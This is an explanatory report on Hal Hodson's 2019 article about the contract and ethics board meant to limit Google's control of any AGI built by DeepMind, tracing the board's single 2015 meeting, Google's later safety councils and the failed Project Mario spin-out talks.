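# Hal Hodson's 1843 report on DeepMind and Google: what it claimed and what later reporting showed

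## What did the 1843 article report, and how was it received?

In March 2019, The Economist's magazine 1843 published *DeepMind and Google: the battle to control artificial intelligence*, an article by the journalist Hal Hodson. Hodson reported that DeepMind, a London artificial intelligence laboratory, and Google, which had bought it five years earlier, had signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement (the Review Agreement). Under it, an Ethics Board would control any artificial general intelligence (AGI) that DeepMind built. AGI is a hypothetical AI system that can do intellectual tasks in general at least as well as people. This account of the article relies on other outlets' reports and quotations of it.

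Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build AGI. Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former chess prodigy, ran the company until 2026, when he stepped down as chief executive to take a role closer to its scientific work (Axios, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, 2026). When Hodson's article appeared, the laboratory was best known for programs that played games. AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, in 2016, and AlphaStar had beaten professionals at StarCraft II.

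Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for more than $500 million, according to Silicon Republic's *Google acquires AI start-up DeepMind Technologies for US$500m* (2014). Google's chief executive, Larry Page, reportedly led the purchase himself. Facebook had also wanted to buy DeepMind, which makes it more plausible that the founders could ask Google for unusual conditions.

### The ethics board before 2019

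One of those conditions, an ethics board, became public almost at once, when the technology news site The Information reported it in January 2014. The news set off much speculation, because Google had bought seven robotics companies the month before, including Boston Dynamics, which held contracts with the US military. In February, the ethicists Lin and Selinger (2014) asked in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board* what worried DeepMind so much that it had insisted on a board. They wrote that the board might be a basic precaution or a last-ditch attempt to save humanity from extinction. They compared DeepMind to a gun seller who first makes sure that the customer knows how to be a responsible owner. Hodson's article would also describe DeepMind, the seller, as setting terms for Google, the buyer. Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, welcomed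 the board as a step towards addressing the risks of more capable AI.

Both Hassabis and Suleyman later indicated that the board members' names would come out. In Technology Review's profile *How Google Plans to Solve Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Hassabis said this would probably happen "shortly". The members included lawyers and businesspeople. He said that DeepMind's engineers did not yet need ethics advice when planning experiments, and that the meetings were "more about getting everyone up to speed". He was also trying to convene a similar external board that several computing companies would share.

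The Guardian found that DeepMind would not name the board's members. In April 2018, Shead (2018) complained in a Forbes article, *Google's Mysterious AI Ethics Board Should Be Transparent Like Axon's*, that outsiders still did not know who sat on the board, how often it met or what it discussed. He noted that Suleyman, who had lobbied for the board's creation, had said in 2016 that Google would publish the list. Shead held up as an example Axon, the American company that makes the Taser, which had just announced its own AI ethics board.

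Even the board's starting date was unclear. Shead reported that Google set it up in 2014, while Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI’s potential impact on society* (2017) cited a Guardian report that the board convened in early 2016. Both can be true if Google agreed to the board in 2014 and the members first met two years later, but neither company explained the gap.

Who chose the ethics board's members matters more for judging what Hodson later wrote. According to Nature World News (2016), an interviewer asked Suleyman at the end of 2016 what gave Google the right to pick the board without any oversight, and he answered that he had said exactly the same thing to Larry Page. The interviewer assumed that Google picked the members, and in that account Suleyman did not correct him or her. A board that Google appoints differs from one that DeepMind's founders run, even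 if the founders have seats on it.

In October 2017 DeepMind added a second ethics body with a confusingly similar name. Legassick and Harding (2017), in *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*, described a research unit that would study the effects of AI on society. The unit was public from the start and planned to publish all its research. Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups* listed six independent fellows, eight full-time researchers and nine partner institutions. The fellows included the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the climate negotiator Christiana Figueres. Quartz observed that the unit had no evident brief to examine DeepMind's own work and was separate from the secret board. Another separate panel, of nine outside experts, reviewed DeepMind's work with Britain's National Health Service.

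Suleyman also told Wired UK at the time that the secret board concentrated on ethical questions about AGI, which Quartz described as a problem with a 10-to-30-year outlook. More than a year before Hodson's article, it was therefore already public that the board existed, that DeepMind had played a part in demanding it, and that it was concerned with AGI. Nothing public suggested that the board had any legal power, and Hassabis's remarks in 2016 made it sound like a discussion group.

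### What Hodson reported, and on whose word

The article's main addition was the Review Agreement, a contract between DeepMind and Google. 9to5Google's *DeepMind will control any artificial general intelligence it creates, not Alphabet/Google*, the most detailed retelling, quotes the passage that introduced it. In this account, DeepMind could have stayed independent, but Google offered computing power and money, and the founders negotiated protection in return. The agreement prevented Google from "unilaterally" taking over DeepMind's intellectual property. The two sides signed it in the year leading up to the acquisition, "according to a person familiar with the transaction".

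The article also reported that the Ethics Board would control any AGI that DeepMind made, "whenever it may be created". The same unnamed person thought the board was more than a cosmetic concession by Google, and that it gave DeepMind "solid legal backing" for keeping hold of its most valuable and potentially most dangerous technology.

The contract's scope is uncertain because one of these passages refers to DeepMind's intellectual property in general and the other only to AGI. The narrower reading fits better with what Google was doing in 2019, when, according to 9to5Google, DeepMind's systems were already helping to manage energy use in Google's data centres and running the Adaptive Brightness feature on Android phones. Even if the contract did prevent Google from taking everyday technology unilaterally, DeepMind could still provide it.

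The article reported less about the board's membership. 9to5Google states that nobody outside knew exactly who sat on the board, and that all three founders were rumoured to be members. It gives no source for the rumour, not even an anonymous one, so the founders' seats are the most weakly supported of the claims about the board.

Hodson also described tension inside the company. DeepMind had started a health division in 2016 to help hospitals run more smoothly and to monitor patients. Two years later Google announced Google Health and absorbed the division, which also raised fears about patients' privacy. Futurism reports that DeepMind and its partner hospitals had little notice, and that people close to the matter told Hodson that staff were resentful and angry. The magazine granted these people anonymity because they had signed non-disclosure agreements.

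Some of the same people doubted that DeepMind would reach AGI at all, pointing to little-known weaknesses behind its publicised successes. DeepMind relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a reward such as a score or a win. This works well in games, where the rules are fixed, the score is unambiguous and the program can play millions of rounds, but most tasks that people do lack those features. According to 9to5Google's summary, the article argued that reinforcement learning might not lead to AGI and that the underlying science was still in flux. Futurism said more bluntly that there was no clear roadmap to the new technology that AGI would need.

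If the sceptics were right, the Review Agreement, the article's main disclosure, governed something DeepMind was never going to build, and Google had given up little by signing it. That may help explain why Google accepted the agreement, though the retellings contain no evidence that it reasoned this way.

### What such sourcing can support

Some of the claims are easier to check than others. Google itself announced that it was taking over the health unit, so readers had to rely on Hodson's sources only for how the staff felt about it, and more than one person described that. The doubts about AGI were opinions on a scientific question that many researchers outside DeepMind were also debating, and readers could weigh them against published work.

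In 9to5Google's account, the claims about the contract's existence, date and legal strength all come from one unnamed person, so any doubt about that source applies to all three. Someone "familiar with the transaction" could be a lawyer, an executive, an investor or an adviser, on either side of the deal. The side matters most for the claim about legal strength, because someone from DeepMind would have had more reason than someone from Google to present the protection as strong, to colleagues and recruits as much as to a reporter.

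The claim has some support. The article gave a formal title and an approximate date for the contract, which the companies could easily have denied if they were wrong. The claim also fit what was already public: the purchase came with an ethics board, and Suleyman had said that the board dealt with AGI. A reader in 2019 could reasonably conclude that such a contract probably existed, and that at least one person close to the deal believed it was binding.

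How much force it had is a question that only the text could answer, and neither company had published the text. Several terms would decide it:

- How the contract defined AGI, and who would declare that DeepMind had built one. If Google could dispute the declaration, it could keep the clause from ever taking effect.
- Who appointed and removed the board's members, how many there were, and how they voted.
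- What "control" covered. It might mean a veto over particular uses, a right to decide who had access to the system, or possession of the code and the trained model.
- Who could amend or end the contract. After January 2014 Google owned DeepMind, and a promise between a company and its owner is fragile if the two can change it by agreement and the owner chooses the directors on both sides.
- Who could go to court over a breach, and whether a court could order Google to give something up or only to pay damages.

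The Review Agreement was signed before Google's 2015 reorganisation under a new holding company, Alphabet, which has owned both Google and DeepMind since then. 9to5Google wrote that the agreement "presumably" now applied to the wider group, but that was the outlet's guess. Whether a contract binds a parent company created after it was signed depends on its wording and on how the lawyers carried out the reorganisation.

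No one could observe the contract's central clause in operation, because it would take effect only once DeepMind had built an AGI, which it had not done by 2019. Google's good behaviour up to then would have looked the same whether the contract was strong, weak or nonexistent, so confirmation had to come from documents or further witnesses.

### How other outlets retold it

Most outlets that repeated the story kept its outline but changed its account of who held the power. 9to5Google wrote in its article that the Ethics Board would have "sole control" of any AGI, but its headline gave that control to DeepMind. The two statements agree only if the board answers to DeepMind, and 9to5Google wrote that the board's membership was unknown.

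Futurism asserted that the ethics board was "controlled by Hassabis and his original team, rather than Google", but that depended on the number of seats, which was not public. Three founders would have a majority on a board of five but could be outvoted on a board of nine. Hassabis mentioned lawyers and businesspeople in 2016, which suggests that the founders were not the only members. Futurism's last paragraph was more careful, saying only that the safeguards "could mean" that the technology would stay with Hassabis and his team.

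Two years later, The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* (2021) repeated an even stronger claim, recalling a report from The Economist that the board "even held ownership" over any AGI. Ownership goes further than control, because an owner can normally sell a thing, license it or leave it to someone else, whereas a board with control might only approve or forbid certain uses while Google still owned the company, the patents and the machines. A board would also need its own legal form, such as a trust or a company, before it could own software. The passages that 9to5Google quotes mention control but not a transfer of property.

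In *Google Turns Down DeepMind’s Autonomy Bid*, also from 2021, Analytics India Magazine kept the word "control" but wrote that DeepMind got its ethics board in 2017. The public research unit opened that year, and the magazine seems to have mistaken it for the board. The mistake matters because it implies that the unit's researchers and outside fellows had authority over AGI, which they did not.

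A March 2019 post from the website Mysterious Universe, which survives as a repost on the blog kleangpost247, reversed the article's claim. It said that Google had dictated the agreement before it would buy DeepMind, and that the terms let Google "immediately take control" of any AGI. According to the passage that 9to5Google quotes, the arrangement existed to stop Google from taking control on its own. The post also wrongly treats Ethics & Society as an enlarged version of the secret board, and it seems to treat DeepMind as the name of a single AI system that might "go rogue" if a board tried to restrain it. These errors help explain the reversal, since a contract about controlling DeepMind's AI would then look like a contract that lets Google restrain a machine. The post's version has no value as evidence about the contract.

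None of these five accounts quotes a reply from DeepMind or Google to Hodson's article, a later comment from Hodson, or an assessment by an AI governance researcher. The Verge printed a statement from a DeepMind spokesperson, but the spokesperson was responding to The Wall Street Journal's 2021 report that Google had ended talks on giving DeepMind more independence. The spokesperson said that the company had explored different structures within Alphabet over the years and enjoyed "operational autonomy". The statement does not mention the Review Agreement or the Ethics Board.

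The board's membership also remained secret after the article was published. On 26 March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to advise it on matters such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning, and named all eight members, who came from universities and public policy. Shead (2019), in *Google Announced An AI Advisory Council*, wrote in Forbes the next day that the board dating from the DeepMind purchase was still a mystery.

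## Was there a contract limiting Google's control, and did its board work?

Between 2023 and 2026, people close to the sale of DeepMind told journalists much more about its terms. Their accounts make it nearly certain that Google accepted limits on its control of the lab, but are less clear about what those limits meant for AGI. The board seems to have met only once in its original form. Neither company has said whether the contract still binds Google.

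### The bargaining with Google

Hassabis had always told his employees that DeepMind would stay independent, which he thought was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), in The New York Times, reported that an auction changed his mind. Geoffrey Hinton, a University of Toronto professor, and two of his graduate students had published a breakthrough in image recognition in 2012, then offered themselves as a group to the highest bidder. DeepMind bid but quickly dropped out, and Google won at $44 million. Hassabis saw how much the large companies would pay for researchers and decided he had to sell.

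By the end of 2012, Google and Facebook were both trying to buy DeepMind. The founders' conditions were that nobody could use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists had to oversee its AGI technology. Google offered $650 million. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook offered the founders a larger personal payout but refused the conditions.

Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a book about Hassabis and DeepMind, describes the bargaining with Google in 2013. In Mallaby's account, Suleyman argued for oversight independent of Google, and the terms included a ban on military uses and a review board of founders and outside figures. A LessWrong review of the book says Suleyman was the keenest of DeepMind's leaders to press Google for "an ethics and safety board". Suleyman told The New York Times that he saw no contradiction in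 building a technology whose dangers worried him, because the aim was to reduce the harm and keep the benefits.

Mallaby also has an on-the-record account from Don Harrison, who negotiated for Google. Harrison said that the structure reduced Google's control over an asset it was paying for. This is better evidence than Hodson's single anonymous source, because Harrison took part in the talks and had little to gain from saying that he conceded control, although a concession to safety does make Google look responsible in hindsight.

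The story about Facebook supports the same conclusion. If it is right, the founders turned down more money for themselves to keep their conditions, and Zuckerberg thought the conditions would burden an owner. But the founders may have had other reasons to prefer Google, such as its computing power, and the story flatters them, which is a reason to treat it with caution.

None of this proves that the two sides signed a separate document called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. Metz and colleagues mention only conditions for the sale. The published excerpts from Mallaby's book confirm a board and limits on Google but do not use the contract's title. The only source for the title and signing date is therefore an unnamed person in Hodson's article, as quoted by 9to5Google. The reported date, in the year before January 2014, is consistent with the 2013 negotiations.

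Lawyers on a deal of this size are unlikely to have left such conditions unwritten. The main uncertainty is whether they wrote a separate contract or put the conditions in the sale agreement. A separate contract could have had its own rules for amendment and given rights to people who were not selling shares, such as the board's members.

### What the terms covered

Hodson reported that the Ethics Board would control DeepMind's AGI, while Metz and colleagues wrote that a board had to oversee it. Oversight might mean only inspecting, questioning and advising, without the power to decide that control implies. The verb in a newspaper's one-sentence summary is not enough to establish what the contract said. Harrison's remark supports the stronger reading, because a purely advisory board would have left Google's control intact. But the ban on military uses would also have reduced that control,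 and he may have had both in mind.

The view that the board was concerned only with AGI, and not with everything DeepMind made, is better supported. According to Nature World News, Suleyman said this in 2016 and said the risks the board was meant to address were decades away.

Mallaby's account also supports the rumour that the founders had seats on the board. The board was therefore meant to be independent of Google, but not of DeepMind's leaders. It would have brought in outside judgement and also let the founders keep some say over their technology after selling it.

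Unlike the AGI clause, the military ban applied to all of DeepMind's technology from the day of the sale, and employees or outsiders could notice a breach. Google has since signed an AI deal with the Pentagon, as a former employee recounts in *Why I left Google DeepMind*.

### The meeting at SpaceX

In 2014, after Google bought DeepMind, 9to5Google's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google* described the board as something Hassabis was still working on. Metz and colleagues report that it did not meet until 14 August 2015, about a year and a half after the sale. Three people familiar with the meeting told them it took place at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, in a conference room just outside Musk's office.

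Musk had invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor its work, according to Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, an extract from his biography of Musk. When Musk heard at the end of 2013 that Google planned to buy the company, he and his friend Luke Nosek tried to raise money to stop the sale. Musk told Hassabis on a Skype call that Larry Page should not control the future of AI. The sale went ahead and ended Musk's stake. Page then agreed to create what Isaacson calls a "safety council", with Musk as a member.

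Page and Hassabis came to the meeting, along with Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, and a few others. Page and Schmidt led the company that the board was supposed to restrain, which would have made it awkward to discuss how far anyone should trust Google with AGI.

Isaacson writes that this was the council's "first and only meeting", and that Musk thought the whole thing was basically bullshit. Musk was not a neutral judge, since he distrusted Page and was about to help found a competitor. But Mallaby, whose subject is Hassabis, also writes that the meeting reached no conclusions.

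Isaacson places the meeting before Musk's conversation with President Obama in May 2015, while Metz and colleagues place it in August. The August date is more convincing because it is exact and Metz and colleagues had three sources for the meeting. The accounts also disagree about when Page accused Musk of favouring his own species. Isaacson sets that argument at Musk's birthday party in 2013, while Metz and colleagues, who spoke to two of the guests, set it at the party in July 2015. The two men may have had the same argument twice.

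The date affects the explanation for the board's failure. In Isaacson's version, Musk tried the board, found it useless and only then looked for other ways to counter Google. In the newspaper's version, he dined with Sam Altman and several researchers a few weeks after the July party, and that dinner led to OpenAI. On that account, Musk would have been attending DeepMind's ethics board and discussing a rival laboratory at almost the same time.

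OpenAI was announced in December 2015 with backing from both Musk and Hoffman (Lashinsky, 2015, *Why Elon Musk and Reid Hoffman are Funding Smart Machines*, Fortune). Mallaby writes that the board lost its purpose when Musk helped to found OpenAI. Reviewers of advanced AI need to see confidential research, and DeepMind could not comfortably show its research to two people who were funding a competitor.

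The founders still talked about the board in 2016 and 2017 as if it were active, and the Guardian reported that it started in early 2016, months after the meeting at SpaceX. Google and DeepMind may have formed a second board without Musk, which would explain the later date. Or the founders may have been generously describing a group that had stopped meeting. No account mentions a decision made by any version of the board.

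The board also had little to decide. It was set up to govern AGI, and in the summer of 2015 DeepMind's best-known system played old Atari games. Regular meetings would still have been useful, because members who followed the research would be far better prepared to judge an AGI than people first brought together after someone had built one.

### Google's own councils

In 2013 DeepMind's founders bargained for reviewers who did not answer to the buyer. But from 2021 an Advanced Technology Review Council, made up of Google executives, was to review DeepMind's work.

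Further councils followed after Google merged DeepMind with its Google Brain research team in 2023 to form Google DeepMind. In April 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) described an AGI Safety Council led by Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder who is now its chief AGI scientist. The division also has a Responsibility and Safety Council. Isaac and Larter (2025) write in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* that this council monitors emerging risks, reviews ethics and safety assessments, and puts technical and policy protections in place.

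Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the most senior of the new bodies, the AGI Futures Council. Its members come from Google's senior management and Alphabet's board of directors. They discuss the long-term effects of AGI, including how to spread its benefits, which safety and security problems to prioritize, and what national and international standards should require. The council gives "perspectives and recommendations" to those same two groups, and Google mentions no power to block a project.

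Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum has such a power, because it approves model releases. It is the closest current counterpart to the Ethics Board Hodson described, but it sits inside the company, and its approval concerns release. A developer can use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it. If the Ethics Board really was meant to control an AGI from the moment DeepMind created it, its authority would have covered that period of internal use too.

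Outsiders now take part mainly as testers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested Google DeepMind's most capable models since November 2023, and companies such as Apollo Research assessed its Gemini 3 model. These testers can find problems the company has missed, but neither Google nor Isaac and Larter mention any right for them to stop a release.

### Whether the contract still binds Google

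The new councils could exist alongside the Review Agreement, which would not normally have ended just because its board was inactive. A contract ends when the parties have done what they promised or agree to end it, when one of its own terms ends it, or when a serious breach or a court releases one side. A clause about AGI required nothing of Google in 2015 or 2021, when there was no AGI. Unless the contract also required regular meetings, Google could have let the board stop meeting without breaking any promise.

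Much would then depend on how the contract works when the board has no members. If it forbids Google to use an AGI without the board's written approval, Google would have to fill the seats before going ahead. If it instead lets Google proceed unless the board objects within a month, Google could go ahead once the month had passed. The rules on appointments also matter, because if new members needed Google's consent, Google could keep the seats vacant.

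Who signed the contract also matters, because Google could easily cancel a contract with its own subsidiary. If the founders signed as individuals, they would have rights of their own, and Google would probably need their consent to end or change it. Harrison's remark shows that Google gave up some control in 2013, but not whether it later took that control back.

Google's 2026 description of its governance forums does not list an Ethics Board. This is only weak evidence that the contract has ended, because Google did not disclose the board's membership when it was supposed to be active, and a clause that takes effect only when AGI is developed would not require a standing forum.

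### Who would decide that AGI exists

The question has become more pressing. In May 2026 Hassabis said that AGI could arrive in four years or sooner, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). A few months later he told his staff that it felt "close at hand", in a message Google published with one from its chief executive, Sundar Pichai (Pichai and Hassabis, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*).

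People can agree about what a system does and still disagree about whether it is an AGI. Google (2025) defines AGI as AI that is "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". "Humans" could mean average adults or the best expert in each field, and "most" depends on which tasks are counted. Two other definitions are stricter. Metz and colleagues describe the founders' original goal as a machine that could do anything the brain could do. In Isaacson's account of Musk's AI plans, a full AGI must navigate the physical world as well as converse. A system that worked only with text and code might meet Google's definition years before it met either of the others.

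AGI might never take the form of a single system. In December 2025, Google researchers examined the possibility that it will emerge as a network of specialised agents that together do what none could do alone. A clause from 2013 about any AGI that DeepMind built might not cover such a network, particularly if other teams or companies had made some of the agents.

The people who decide whether a system is an AGI may have a stake in the answer. If declaring an AGI takes control away from Google, its managers have a reason to say that a system falls short, while founders on the board have a reason to say that it qualifies. Hassabis is now chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs the division and oversees its Gemini models, would probably be the first executive to learn that a model might be an AGI, and he reports to Pichai, the head of the company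 that the clause would restrain.

A contract can reduce this problem by naming a neutral judge or tying the clause to a measurable result. Google uses measurable thresholds in its Frontier Safety Framework, its rules for handling severe risks from its models. These thresholds, called "Critical Capability Levels", mark the point where a model could do severe harm without added protections, for example by helping with cyberattacks or manipulating people. A model can reach one of these levels whether or not anyone calls it an AGI. But Google sets the levels itself, and although outside testers assessed Gemini 3, Google judged whether the model was safe to deploy and concluded that it was.

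## What were DeepMind and Google negotiating when the article appeared?

When Hodson's article appeared in March 2019, DeepMind and Google had been negotiating for more than three years over a spin-out, which would have made the laboratory a partly or wholly separate company. DeepMind code-named the talks Project Mario. By March 2019, Google had signed an outline deal to give an independent DeepMind $15 billion, and had probably already backed away from it. The public heard about the talks only in May 2021, after Google had ended them.

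Most of the detail comes from Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, which has a chapter on the attempted spin-out. At a Council on Foreign Relations event (*CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*), Mallaby said that he had interviewed Hassabis for more than thirty hours and had spoken to about a hundred other people. They included critics such as Suleyman, whom the Council's page for the book (2026) calls Hassabis's "estranged cofounder". Hassabis saw the text before publication and could comment on it, but Mallaby did not promise to change anything. Hassabis disliked the spin-out chapter.

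This access probably makes the book more reliable on what DeepMind wanted than on why Google's executives acted as they did. The book may also favour Hassabis's view of his own motives. Mallaby told the audience that Hassabis sincerely cares about safety, and called him the smartest person he had met while working on the book. But Hassabis's dislike of the chapter suggests that Mallaby did not write it to please him.

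The journalist Parmy Olson reported the same attempt before Mallaby did, first for The Wall Street Journal and then in her book *Supremacy*. She also described it on the podcast Keen On America in November 2024. Her account there agrees with Mallaby's on the main points, including the $15 billion, though the two may have shared some sources. She was speaking from memory and got some dates wrong, such as the year Google bought DeepMind, so her account is less reliable for dates than for events.

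### The offer of a nine-member board

In August 2015, the month DeepMind's ethics board met at SpaceX, Google announced that it would reorganise under Alphabet. Projects such as the driverless-car business Waymo and the life-sciences group Verily could become separate companies within Alphabet. According to Olson, DeepMind's founders heard that DeepMind could do the same.

In Mallaby's account, the offer that followed was a "3-3-3" board, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. A decision would need five of the nine votes, so if DeepMind's and Alphabet's members voted as opposing blocs, either side would need two of the three independents to win.

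Google could fear that three people from DeepMind and two independents would stop it from using technology it had funded, while its competitors remained free to build the same thing. DeepMind's founders had the opposite worry, that the independents might hesitate to overrule Alphabet because it would supply the laboratory's money and computers. If just two independents sided with Alphabet, the founders would lose under rules they had accepted.

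Both sides therefore had reason to fight over who appointed the independents, because the board would magnify a modest lean among them. Suppose that each of the three sides with DeepMind with probability *p*, regardless of what the others do. DeepMind wins if at least two of them agree with it, which has a probability of 3*p*² − 2*p*³. It wins half the votes if *p* is 0.5, about 65 percent if *p* is 0.6, and about 78 percent if *p* is 0.7.

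The vote could also tie at four to four if one independent stayed away and the other two disagreed. A tie would help Google if DeepMind needed a majority to block a use of its technology, but it would help DeepMind if Google needed a majority to go ahead. These counts hold only if DeepMind's three members vote together and Alphabet's three do the same. If one of DeepMind's members voted with Alphabet, Alphabet would need only one independent.

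For the founders, such a board was not clearly better than what they already had. If Hodson's source was right, the Review Agreement already gave control of any AGI to an Ethics Board. A 3-3-3 board might have had a say over much more of DeepMind's work, but Alphabet would have had a guaranteed third of the votes.

### Pichai's objection

A term sheet followed in 2016. Sundar Pichai, who had become Google's chief executive in the reorganisation, objected to letting DeepMind go because AI was central to Google's products. Waymo was easier to separate, since Google's search engine and advertising business did not depend on driverless cars.

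The founders had also lost some of their access to the top of the company. Olson says Larry Page had a special bond with Hassabis and trusted him enough to give DeepMind a great deal of independence. Page's father was a computer scientist who worked on AI, and Page believed in AGI. As Page withdrew from running Google, Hassabis had to deal more with Pichai, who had not bought DeepMind or negotiated its original conditions.

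The LessWrong *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine* describes significant tension between Hassabis and Pichai around 2017, and describes Pichai as seeming a bit short-sighted about the potential of AI. But he objected to the spin-out because he thought AI was too important to give up. He may have seen its value in search and phones long before he took the idea of AGI seriously. That would have made the talks harder, since the founders wanted independence because of AGI, which did not yet exist, while Pichai would have been judging what Google might lose within a few years.

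### Outside money and a company without shares

DeepMind's leaders also planned to raise $5 billion from outside Google, and Reid Hoffman pledged $1 billion of it. The alliance was surprising because Hoffman had attended the SpaceX meeting and then backed OpenAI. A passage from Mallaby's book, quoted in the review, says that he and Musk used what they heard at the meeting to "double-cross" Hassabis. Hassabis was evidently willing to work with Hoffman again if it helped DeepMind leave Google.

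Hoffman's pledge left $4 billion of the $5 billion still to be raised. DeepMind lost £477 million (about $660 million) in 2019, according to The Verge. At that rate, $5 billion would have lasted between seven and eight years, but the losses were still rising. The plan would have funded DeepMind for a time without giving it a permanent source of income, and Google could have made the money run out sooner by charging for computing power.

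The founders wanted the new DeepMind to be what they called a "global interest company" (Olson remembers the name as "general interest corporation"). Legally, it would have been a company limited by guarantee, a form British charities often use. Such a company has no shares and pays no dividends. Its members promise to pay a fixed sum, often only a pound, if it closes with debts, and they normally have the final say over who sits on its board.

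This would have changed Google's position more than a new board would. An owner can usually replace directors whose decisions it dislikes, but nobody can buy a controlling stake in a company without shares. Having no shares would also have made the company harder to fund, because ordinary investors would have had nothing to buy. Outside money would have had to come as gifts, loans or payments for services. Google would have needed some other return for giving up its ownership, most obviously a licence to use DeepMind's technology.

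Olson says the founders spent years with lawyers drafting documents for the new company. They wanted its board to include prominent former politicians and approached people such as Barack Obama and Al Gore. She does not say that either agreed. Overriding a board with such members would have embarrassed Google, but the politicians would have depended on DeepMind's own scientists to explain what its systems could do.

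Pichai proposed splitting DeepMind in two. The natural split would have kept the work that was useful for products inside Google and moved the long-term research out, but the same researchers and methods often contributed to both. DeepMind's research was already used in Google's data centres and Android phones, and an AGI would be more useful for products than anything else the laboratory made. Such a split would have left the two sides arguing over each new discovery.

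### The announcement and the $15 billion

In June 2017 DeepMind's leaders told their staff about the plan. Olson describes what was probably the same occasion, when the company flew its entire staff to Scotland for a retreat and the founders announced that DeepMind would become a separate organisation. She says the staff loved the idea. Days after the June announcement, Google came back with redrafted terms.

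The founders had therefore promised their employees something that Google had not finally agreed to. They may have hoped the announcement would make it harder for Google to back out, since DeepMind's value lay largely in its researchers, who could leave if they were disappointed. But the announcement also put pressure on the founders, who would have to explain any failure to employees who expected independence.

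The talks recovered, and a new term sheet in 2018 set out $15 billion of funding over ten years. Olson, who learned of the term sheet while reporting for her book, says Google signed it and calls the money "a kind of endowment". That is an average of $1.5 billion a year, more than twice what DeepMind lost in 2019. If Google had paid it without conditions, DeepMind would not have needed outside investors for some time.

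But term sheets usually do not bind the parties to complete a deal, and this one never became a final contract. Mallaby says the deal collapsed after April 2018. According to Olson, the founders went ahead on the basis of the term sheet and waited for the spin-out, until Google told Hassabis during the Covid pandemic that it would bring DeepMind closer instead. Both accounts can be right if the $15 billion deal failed first and the two sides kept discussing weaker forms of independence.

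### What Hodson's readers could have known

Hodson's article came out in March 2019, about two years before Google ended the talks. DeepMind was still formally seeking independence at the time, although its best chance had probably passed.

Hodson probably did not report the negotiations in any recognisable form, though he may have alluded to the founders' wish for more independence. Neither 9to5Google nor Futurism mentioned a spin-out when they retold his article. 9to5Google did summarise a passage on how Alphabet's financial tightening did not yet seem to apply to DeepMind, and a writer who included that would probably also have mentioned a plan to leave Google altogether. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal presented its story on the talks, *Google AI Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Gain More Autonomy*, as an exclusive, and Olson's biography on Keen On America credits her as the first to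 report the secret effort. News organisations and authors like to claim that they were first, but The Verge's own story on the talks also recalled Hodson's article and cited it only for the ethics board.

Hodson's source thought the Review Agreement gave DeepMind strong protection, yet the founders, who knew what the contract said, had spent years negotiating for a stronger arrangement. They may have doubted it would hold against a determined owner. Or they may have trusted it on AGI but wanted control over everything else too, including the budget and the systems DeepMind would build on the way to AGI.

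The talks also gave people on DeepMind's side another reason to describe the contract as strong. If Google could not take control of an AGI anyway, it would lose less by letting the laboratory go. Nothing shows that the source had this in mind, but readers in 2019 could not have known how useful the claim was to DeepMind's side in the ongoing negotiation.

### How the talks ended

Olson reported in The Wall Street Journal in May 2021 that Google had ended the negotiations the month before. According to The Verge's summary, the founders had suggested giving DeepMind the legal structure of a non-profit, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. Google replied that this made no sense after it had put so much money into DeepMind. Hassabis announced the end of the negotiations at a meeting of the whole staff, and Olson says the vast majority were very disappointed.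 She assumed the decision came from Pichai but did not know which executive had told Hassabis.

Google's reason only partly explains its change of mind, because it had already spent heavily on DeepMind when it signed a term sheet in 2018 that would have committed it to $15 billion more. Pichai's earlier objection explains it better, because Google had more to lose from a separate DeepMind as AI became more important to its products.

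DeepMind's statement to The Verge about exploring "different structures within the Alphabet group" confirmed the discussions but made them sound like routine planning. A company without shares, partly funded by outsiders and overseen by former politicians, would hardly have been a structure within Alphabet. The "operational autonomy" DeepMind said it had kept is also much less than the founders had asked for. It can mean that a laboratory chooses its own projects and hires its own staff while the parent company decides what happens to the results.

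### Would a separate company have made AI safer?

In Mallaby's book, Hassabis concludes that safety "isn't about governance structures". This was a large change of mind, and a convenient one, because he had spent years trying to build such a structure, had failed to get the one he wanted, and had stayed at Google.

Mallaby defends Hassabis's choice to stay. He argues that AI would have become no safer if Hassabis had left to do physics at Princeton, so "staying at the table" may be a legitimate choice. Mallaby also thinks the head of one laboratory can do little about safety, because making two laboratories safe achieves little if eight others are not. On this view, a well-designed board would at most have slowed DeepMind.

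OpenAI's history gives this argument some support. It began as a non-profit, partly to prevent any one company from controlling AGI, and Olson argues that it and DeepMind both ended up as product arms of large technology companies because their research cost so much. An independent DeepMind would have faced the same costs. Mallaby cites leaked documents suggesting that OpenAI needs about $660 billion before it breaks even, 44 times what Google's term sheet offered DeepMind. DeepMind would probably have had to go back to a large company for money, and might have had to give up some control to get it.

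Mallaby's defence is weaker if the race between laboratories was avoidable. The LessWrong reviewer says Mallaby leans towards thinking it was inevitable, but the reviewer is not convinced, pointing out that countries more hostile to each other than the United States and China have cooperated on nuclear non-proliferation. If cooperation was possible, a DeepMind that answered to a public-spirited board might have been a better partner than a division of Google.

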